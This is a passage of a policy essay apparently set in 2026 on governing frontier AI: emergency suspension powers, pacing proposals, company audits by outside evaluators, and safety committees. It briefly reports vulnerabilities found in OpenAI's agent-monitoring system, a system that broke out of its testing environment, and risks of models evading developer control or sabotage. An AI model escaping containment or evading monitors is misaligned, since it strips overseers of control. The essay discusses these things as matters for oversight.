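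The essay also says that Anthropic had held back the general release of some finished models until it improved the filters that detect misuse. This and the pretraining delay address different dangers, although Johnson (2026) treats them as one event in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Holding back a release only keeps a finished model from the public, whereas delaying pretraining means the next model does not exist yet, so nobody can steal it and it cannot escape.

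| 2026 | Who decided | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | Commerce Department | All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with Mythos partly restored from 26 June | 19 days |
| Late June to July | OpenAI, at the government's request | General release of GPT-5.6 | Weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Some frontier training | Two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
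| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Anthropic's six-week delay was the longest stop in the table, but it may have slowed AI the least. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. The delay was also meant to improve security, and six weeks could be very useful for that.

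Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a voluntary pause is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. Anthropic now gives evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture roughly the access its employees have, so they could provide a better check by looking at what the computers were doing.

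### Two designs for an emergency power

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in July, would replace improvised orders with a defined power. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The danger would have to be present or impending, and involve the model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

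The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding, which would expire after 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted, which the Fable order seems not to have done. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. A developer that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

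Anthropic's own bill would make the government go to court first. *Politico* published the confidential draft on 16 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The thresholds are the same, 50 people or $1 billion, and the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a judge for the order and make its own detailed case, even if an outside evaluator had already reported the danger.

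*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains why many safety advocates were angry. Under the draft bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, which could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the department could never set standards for them.

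| Power | Who decides first | What the government must show | Is the model available during a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 order | Commerce Department | It cited national security without giving details | No |
| H.R. 9925 | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Not once the Secretary issues an order |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court | Imminent catastrophic risk, weighed against the harm of an order | Yes, until the court rules |

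The last column shows the most important difference between the bills. Under H.R. 9925, a developer could lose a model for 45 days because of a government mistake. That is a serious penalty in this industry, equal to 60% of the time GPT-6 Astra spent as OpenAI's newest top model. Anthropic's draft would keep a model that could kill people in use during the legal dispute, even if the developer is wrong. For risks as large as those both bills describe, it makes more sense to suspend the model first and hold the hearing within days.

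Anthropic's caution is understandable after June. Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a capricious administration had targeted it, but also says the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Neither bill would have supported the Fable order on the facts that Anthropic gives, since a few minor, known flaws would cause far less than $1 billion in damage. H.R. 9925 would not fully support Anthropic's defence either. Its exception for information that people can already get elsewhere applies only if the other source is not an AI model, so pointing to GPT-5.5 would not be enough.

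H.R. 9925 might still not prevent federal officials from repeating what they did in June, when they cited national security and used export controls. The bill would be their only way to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but a future administration could again cite a different ground.

The "imminent" requirement in both bills causes another difficulty. A model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon may be very dangerous months before anyone tries to use it that way, and a government lawyer could struggle to call that danger imminent. Amodei's November essay proposes a lower threshold than the draft his company circulated six weeks earlier. He writes that the government should be able to use a well-defined administrative process to block releases, training and internal use that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". He also now wants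 states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

### Slowing AI to the speed of review

An emergency power stops one model at a time, after somebody has noticed a danger. Some people want to slow development itself, so that reviewers have time to finish before the next model arrives.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) explains why he came to support pacing AI development. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act as agents or deceive people in any serious way, so studying them would have revealed little about later dangers. Today's models can do both, and he believes that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outside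 evaluators would confirm that they had, not that development would halt.

The November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

Under the speed limit, a developer that has trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Sixty days would be just enough for American and British testers to review a model one after the other. The rule is fairly easy to understand, although someone would have to decide which models are significantly more capable. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

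Lifland estimates from a model that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a waiting period would give reviewers more time without changing the general direction of AI.

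Amodei describes two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Regulators could block the training or use of models that reach certain capability levels until safety and security have improved to match, or they could limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research and development. He prefers the first because it rewards companies that make their models safer quickly by letting them continue sooner. Johnson reports that Amodei would let CAISI decide when a pause is warranted.

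Lifland prefers limits on computing power. Judging whether a model is safe enough to continue leads to disputes that nobody can settle with today's science, as the Fable case showed on a small scale. A regulator who limits computing power mostly has to count chips and hours. But careful and careless companies get the same allowance, and both can learn to do more with less computation.

Lifland's argument is probably the stronger one for the next few years. Pauses based on capability would depend on measuring what new models can do, which is already difficult with current tests, and companies would stand to gain or lose billions of dollars on each result. A limit on computing power is cruder, but officials could enforce it before the tests improve. They could also combine the two approaches by raising the limit for companies whose safety evidence improves.

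Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that stopping AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough.

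### Rivals at home and in China

A company that slows down alone may just fall behind its competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the most cautious company falls behind, the public is no safer, because the least cautious company then sets the pace of development.

Rival developers could agree to slow down together, but Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products. A law imposing the same waiting period on every large US developer would solve this, but like compulsory testing, it would not bind Chinese developers.

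Amodei estimates that the US lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A five-month delay, the longest in Lifland's estimates for the waiting period, would use up most of a six-month lead but less than half of a 12-month lead. A pause of several years would exceed both.

Amodei would slow China down too, by restricting its access to advanced chips, while seeking agreement with Beijing on safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland instead argues that because the lead is short and the work will take long, the United States needs an agreement with China, and that an American pause would show it was serious. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

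Any such agreement would have to overcome mistrust. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June only days after it reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. People in China may well suspect that an American company asking everyone to slow down wants to protect its lead. Inspectors who could verify a pause would reduce this mistrust more than further essays would.

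Frontier AI needs huge amounts of computing power, and the chips that provide it come from a very specific supply chain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that this gives governments significant leverage over its development. The essay is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, but pessimistic about both.

### Models that nobody can recall

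Anthropic could withdraw Fable in an evening because every customer reached it through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the model's weights on 9 June, people around the world would have had copies by 12 June. The government could have ordered Anthropic to take down the files, but that would not have deleted other people's copies. An emergency suspension under H.R. 9925 would have the same limit.

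For open-weight models, the decision therefore has to come before publication. H.R. 9925 partly addresses this. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can count as a substantial modification, and it would require developers to publish a new risk assessment before or when they release a substantially modified model. However, the developer would write that assessment itself and could publish it on the same day as the weights, which would leave nobody else time to object.

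Open-weight models also limit what a government can achieve by suspending a closed one. If a foreign developer releases an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability eight months later, the suspension has delayed access to that ability by eight months. That delay can still be very useful if hospitals and power companies repair their software in the meantime. It is much less useful against a biological threat if nobody can prepare a defence that quickly.

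### Misuse of the power and the cost of using it

A government that can take a company's main product offline can use that threat to pressure the company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Four months later, another department took Anthropic's best model offline. No public evidence proves that the shutdown was punishment for the refusal. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale. A company in that position has a strong incentive to agree to officials' demands.

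Published criteria, written findings, short deadlines and a judge who can overrule the government would limit the government's power and reduce this danger. Some decisions would still be disputed, because nobody can yet measure these risks precisely. Lifland accepts that the power would bring "many huge problems" but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's safety against their own profits. That position is reasonable if the statute includes these limits, but it is much weaker as a defence of what happened in June.

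Delaying a model also delays its benefits. Amodei, who is asking for the slowdown, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, a year's pause could lead to many deaths, and nobody will be able to identify the people who would have been saved.

What users lose depends on what is stopped. When Anthropic withdrew Fable, customers lost a tool they were using, although they could still use Anthropic's older models. A waiting period on AI research would still let hospitals and drug companies use each new model as soon as it passed its safety tests, but it would delay later models. Under H.R. 9925, licensed auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. They would have to compare future medical discoveries with attacks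 that nobody has attempted.

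## Audits of whole companies by private auditors

Under H.R. 9925, private auditors licensed by the government would compare those benefits and risks. They would examine a developer as a whole, including its staff, records, security and unreleased models.

### Why auditors examine the company

A test of a model can miss dangers that come from how the company uses it. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems that may misbehave, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July, according to Bot Mutiny. These were in the software OpenAI had built around the model, so nobody could have found them by prompting the model. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

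Models that only a developer's employees use can also cause trouble. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin points to an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. An auditor who reviews only the models on sale would not detect such an event.

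On security, an auditor can check who has access to a model's weights and whether anyone reads the access logs.

Auditors can also examine how a company makes its safety decisions. A developer might run excellent tests and then release the model before the people in charge have read the results. An auditor with access to emails, meeting records and staff can find out who knew what on the day of the decision.

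Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one of its parts. They want auditors to consider four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. An auditor who covers all four may examine each less thoroughly than a specialist would, so company audits will still need model reviews as evidence.

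### From scope to published report

An audit begins with an agreement on its scope, meaning which questions the auditors will answer and for what period. The scope can shrink during the audit. In METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on the subject, but the change deprived the public of a figure that would have helped it judge Anthropic's promises.

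H.R. 9925 would entitle auditors to unredacted access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. For the yearly audit, the developer could require them to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. These precautions are sensible when the material could help a competitor or a spy, but they make it harder for auditors to check their own work later.

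The auditors then compare what the company claims with what it did. Suppose a company promises that its safety team approves every release. The auditors could pick ten releases, find the approvals and see whether any were signed after the launch. They could also interview the people who signed, separately from their managers. For technical claims, they may need to repeat an experiment or go through the logs of a training run.

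H.R. 9925 sets a timetable for what happens once a licensed auditor, or IVO, finishes a report on one of the largest developers:

1. The IVO sends the report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
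4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

Sending the report to the developer and officials at the same time keeps the developer from having it softened before officials see it. But officials may then receive a report with factual mistakes that the developer could easily have corrected. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a formal opportunity to correct facts without letting them influence the conclusions.

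The developer may remove trade secrets and security details from the public version, but it must describe and justify what it removed. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad. The department would then have 30 days to review the redaction and could read the full report.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors could follow all of these steps and still deserve different amounts of trust, because one might check a company's statements while the other only repeats them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show an audit's readers this difference.

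| Level | What the auditors examine | What they take on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company tells them | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | The company more broadly, with more non-public information | Less of what the company tells them | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
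| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | No |
| AAL-4 | The same, closely enough to rule out significant deception | Nothing that could hide significant deception | No |

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and want developers, governments and donors to fund the research that would make the two highest levels possible.

Neither of the feasible levels can rule out deliberate deception by a company, such as hiding a training run. After a 2025 review of Anthropic's claims about sabotage by its models, METR acknowledged that its own practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

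How much this matters depends on the audit's purpose. AAL-2 should be enough to catch an honest company that is too confident in its own safety work, which is probably the more common problem. Verifying an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down would take something close to AAL-4, because each side would expect the other to cheat. Nobody can do audits at that level yet.

Many of the paper's co-authors have a stake in auditing. They include people from METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, all of which could get more work if audits became standard. But they are also among the few people who have tried to do this work, and they admit in the paper that half of the proposed scale is out of reach.

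### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows what an auditor can learn with deep access. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the access was "unprecedented" and included forecasts for a future model. However, Lorica notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

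METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

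METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. AI still could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

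The estimate could be too high or too low. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more dramatic than it is. The best models are running out of room to improve on many benchmarks. Fast progress on tasks with clear answers may not mean equally fast progress on messier work.

The public cannot check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR explains that the company had the right to remove any non-public information. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the things METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of what was missing.

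Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace could help competitors do the same, and the audit would then add to the acceleration it was meant to warn about. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep the information secret, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed.

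Giving the full version to someone who can keep it confidential would partly solve this. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it. Under H.R. 9925, the Commerce Department and the attorney general could see an IVO's complete report and supporting materials on request.

### What METR found in the August risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and METR has reviewed several. The February 2026 report did not persuade METR (2026). METR's reviewers found that a staff survey Anthropic had cited was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. They also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

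Anthropic's next report to be reviewed this way appeared in August, in public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

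METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was arguably accurate, since the figure was 1.97, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the problem. This is the best evidence so far that company audits can find things that public disclosure leaves out.

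The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who read METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, thought Anthropic had crossed it.

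METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date of those models. That is a long delay for a threshold meant to give early warning, and one and a half times as long as GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's top model. The finding was still useful because it concerned a trend at the company that continued after the July models became outdated. But if research keeps accelerating, more and more progress will happen during a four-month delay.

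### Evaluators who work inside the company

One way to shorten the delay is to keep auditors inside the company. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announces that a team from METR has started work on these terms. Anthropic has also held early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, and has signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

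Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk teams, Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes under this arrangement. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. These terms are much better for the public than those of the November assessment, where Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. However, a category such as model architecture could still cover much of the important information.

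The arrangement should help with timing. Evaluators who already have accounts and know the staff do not need weeks to negotiate access, and they can examine a training run while it is in progress. They may also hear about problems informally, which an auditor who visits twice a year probably would not.

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's work is especially hard to repeat, because another team would also need Anthropic to give it access.

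Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators keep resident examiners in the largest banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

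Gyges wrote in September, a month before Anthropic published the terms, and the ban on vetoes answers part of the criticism. So does METR's record of publicly faulting two of Anthropic's risk reports. But Gyges is right about authority. A bank examiner works for a government that can fine or close the bank, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR could do little except tell people about it.

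### From regulatory markets to H.R. 9925

A law could give private auditors the authority that METR lacks. The best-known design is in *Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the industry must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government supervises the regulators and can take away their licences if the outcomes are poor.

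The arguments for private auditors are mainly speed and skill. A US agency that wants to change a binding rule usually has to publish a proposal, collect comments and respond to them. A private auditor could replace an outdated test within weeks. It could also pay enough to hire people who would otherwise work for the developers, and a firm that invented a better method would have a reason to use it. The risk is that companies will choose the most lenient auditor. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this, so their scheme still needs officials who understand AI well enough to spot a bad auditor.

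Illinois legislators adapted the idea in the audit provisions of SB 315. DLA Piper explains that the June 2026 draft of the federal Great American AI Act would have had CAISI license the IVOs, which would have checked each large developer twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked. According to a summary from Obernolte's office, the draft set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue and authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

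H.R. 9925, which replaced that part of the draft in July, divides the work in two. A yearly audit, which any competent third party could do without a licence, would check whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. For the largest developers, an IVO would also judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were good enough, which is important because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

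| Design | Developers covered | Auditor | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Over $500 million in revenue | IVO licensed by CAISI | Twice a year, and on request |
| H.R. 9925, yearly audit | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Competent third party | Yearly |
| H.R. 9925, IVO assessment | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | IVO licensed by the Commerce Department | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |

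The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The department could raise this threshold and the financial ones, but not lower them. That seems backwards for computing power, because developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less of it. Both kinds of audit apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and the spending tests, so a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing would escape them, however dangerous its internal models were.

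The IVO assessments could take a long time to start. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and would then have to receive and approve applications. The largest developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire an IVO, which would then have up to six months to produce a report. So the first reports could take two years from when the law passed, plus the time needed to license an IVO. If no suitable organisation ever got a licence, developers would never have to hire one. The yearly audits don't depend on a licence, and developers would have to hire an auditor within a year.

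A separate New York State Senate bill is more gradual. From January 2029, it would require large developers to use verifiers accredited by a state office for their yearly report. The delay would give the state time to see which verifiers do good work before it limits developers' choice. The office would review its rules every year.

### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors of H.R. 9925 come from both parties and support it for different reasons. Obernolte wants oversight that keeps pace with AI without holding back American innovation. Scott Franklin, another Republican, likes the spending thresholds because they spare start-ups the paperwork. Scott Peters, a Democrat, says advice from researchers and campaign groups improved the June draft. Subramanyam calls the situation a "four-alarm fire" and says the bill is imperfect but a step in the right direction.

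OpenAI also supports the bill. Large developers have some selfish reasons to support it. One federal standard is cheaper to follow than many state ones, and a good audit could reassure customers and investors. A company that already pays for safety work may want its competitors to have to do the same.

Many objections to H.R. 9925 concern state law. The bill would override state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, although states could still protect consumers and children. People who trust their state legislature more than Congress think this gives up too much for a federal audit that might be weak. The revised bill that Trahan had ready in December would leave stronger state laws in place, which removes much of this objection but also much of the bill's benefit to companies.

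Others object to compulsory audits in general. R Street's complaint that auditors have no objective measure of safety applies to the IVOs' judgements about benefits and risks. Two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The complaint applies less to the yearly audit, because whether a company did what it promised is usually a question of fact.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

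Under H.R. 9925, the developer would choose its auditor and pay it. For the yearly audit, neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and report its sources of funding. These rules would prevent outright bribery, but an auditor might still worry that a harsh report would lose it next year's contract. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India found that changing who paid them, along with other reforms, made their reports more accurate.

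METR avoids the problem of fees by not charging any, but it still depends on companies for access. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access in future. One member of its team at Anthropic had turned down a job offer there, so METR had a colleague without this conflict review that person's work. METR was right to disclose this. The episode also shows how small the field is, since the people most qualified to audit a developer are often people the developer would like to hire.

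Brundage, who works at AVERI, and colleagues suggest several remedies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting work. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. For example, the government could collect a fee from each developer and assign the auditor itself, which would remove most of the auditor's incentive to please the developer.

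The Federation of American Scientists would have federally funded research centres check the government's model evaluations. These centres could also recheck a sample of company audits. Because they depend on government money, they would be a better safeguard against commercial pressure than against political pressure.

### Finding enough auditors

Nobody has a reliable count of the organisations that could audit a frontier developer. H.R. 9925 would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs are licensed and whether they can meet demand.

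METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the labour involved. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it twice a year at five companies would take about 275 person-weeks, which six full-time people could do. But METR was looking at one main question, and a full audit would also cover security, biological risks, cyberattacks and company governance. If that took ten times as much work, auditing the five companies would require about 60 specialists, many of them with skills that the developers themselves are trying to hire.

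Demand for auditors is also rising suddenly. The White House's 31 December deadline for hiring external auditors will pass before any federal licensing scheme exists. Some companies may hire general consulting firms that are good at auditing procedures but know little about AI. This may be better than no audit, provided nobody mistakes the result for a judgement on whether the models are safe.

H.R. 9925 would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole. A security auditing firm could then bring in biologists for a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues support similar partnerships and propose a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialities, so that an organisation could start with the work it can already do well. They also want legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and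 follow best practice.

H.R. 9925 would go further and make licensed IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. The exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Small non-profits might refuse the work without such protection, because no auditor could pay for a disaster costing billions of dollars. But immunity also gives auditors less reason to be careful. To deter carelessness, the bill relies mostly on the threat of losing the licence, and the department might discover a careless auditor only after the catastrophe.

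Narrower protection from lawsuits would probably work better. Congress could cap an auditor's liability at an amount its insurance could cover, so that careless work would still cost the auditor money.

### What the auditors measure a company against

The yearly audit would check whether a developer had followed its own framework. Auditors could therefore start before anyone has agreed on technical standards, which is a large advantage over the EU's approach to certification. But companies would also have a reason to promise less, because a pledge of "appropriate" testing is almost impossible to violate, unlike a pledge to test every model for eight weeks. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and the quality of the audits would depend heavily on how specific those requirements were.

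IVOs would have more freedom, because each would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence and explain how it would keep them up to date. The department could revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. An auditor could therefore respond to a new danger without waiting for a new rule, as Hadfield and Clark intended. But if IVOs used different methods, companies' results would be hard to compare, and a developer could easily find the auditor whose tests suited it best. CDT's warning that reliable evaluations are hard to build applies to all of these methods.

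To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. The new body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, insurers and donors to pay for public studies of how good the audits are.

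This seems the most useful of the proposed remedies, because an inspector who reads many audits can notice when one audit firm keeps finding no problems. But the inspecting body would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts. It would also need the government's approval for each new standard, and if that took as long as Europe's AI standards have, auditors would be applying rules written for models no longer in use.

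## Review committees inside and outside companies

At some AI companies, a committee decides what to do about an auditor's findings, or oversees that decision. A committee can act quickly, since five people can hold a call the evening before a launch. It can also refuse a release because the evidence is weak, without waiting for an agreed standard.

A committee's powers depend mostly on whom it serves. A board committee consists of a company's directors and can have legal power over the company. An outside expert panel advises the company, which usually picks the panel's members and can dismiss them. A government panel advises officials, who decide whether to act on the advice.

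| Body | Who appoints the members | What they see | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Briefings from company leaders, reports on tests | Yes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Advance notice of some major board actions | Not directly |
| Google's 2019 ethics council | Google | Nothing, because it never met | No |
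| Meta's Oversight Board | Trustees, on the board's proposal | Files on individual posts | No, but they can overrule Meta on a post |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Public material, and company information the Commission requests | No, but they can prompt an investigation |
| US drug advisory committee | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Trial data and the agency's analysis | No |

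Companies rarely publish how often their review committees meet. Google planned four meetings for its council in 2019. The FDA convenes its advisers when it wants advice on a particular product.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four original members (OpenAI, 2024), so he helped review his own company's launches.

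OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) no longer listed Altman as a member of the safety committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. Company leaders would brief them on safety tests for major models, and they gained the authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns.

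In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments from OpenAI that strengthened this power. OpenAI made them so that the two states would not object to its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the new company, can require safety measures, including halting a release. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board but has "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings, as Fortune (2025) reported.

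Kolter described the committee's record in May 2026 while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". The committee's requests for more data had also delayed models on many other occasions. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

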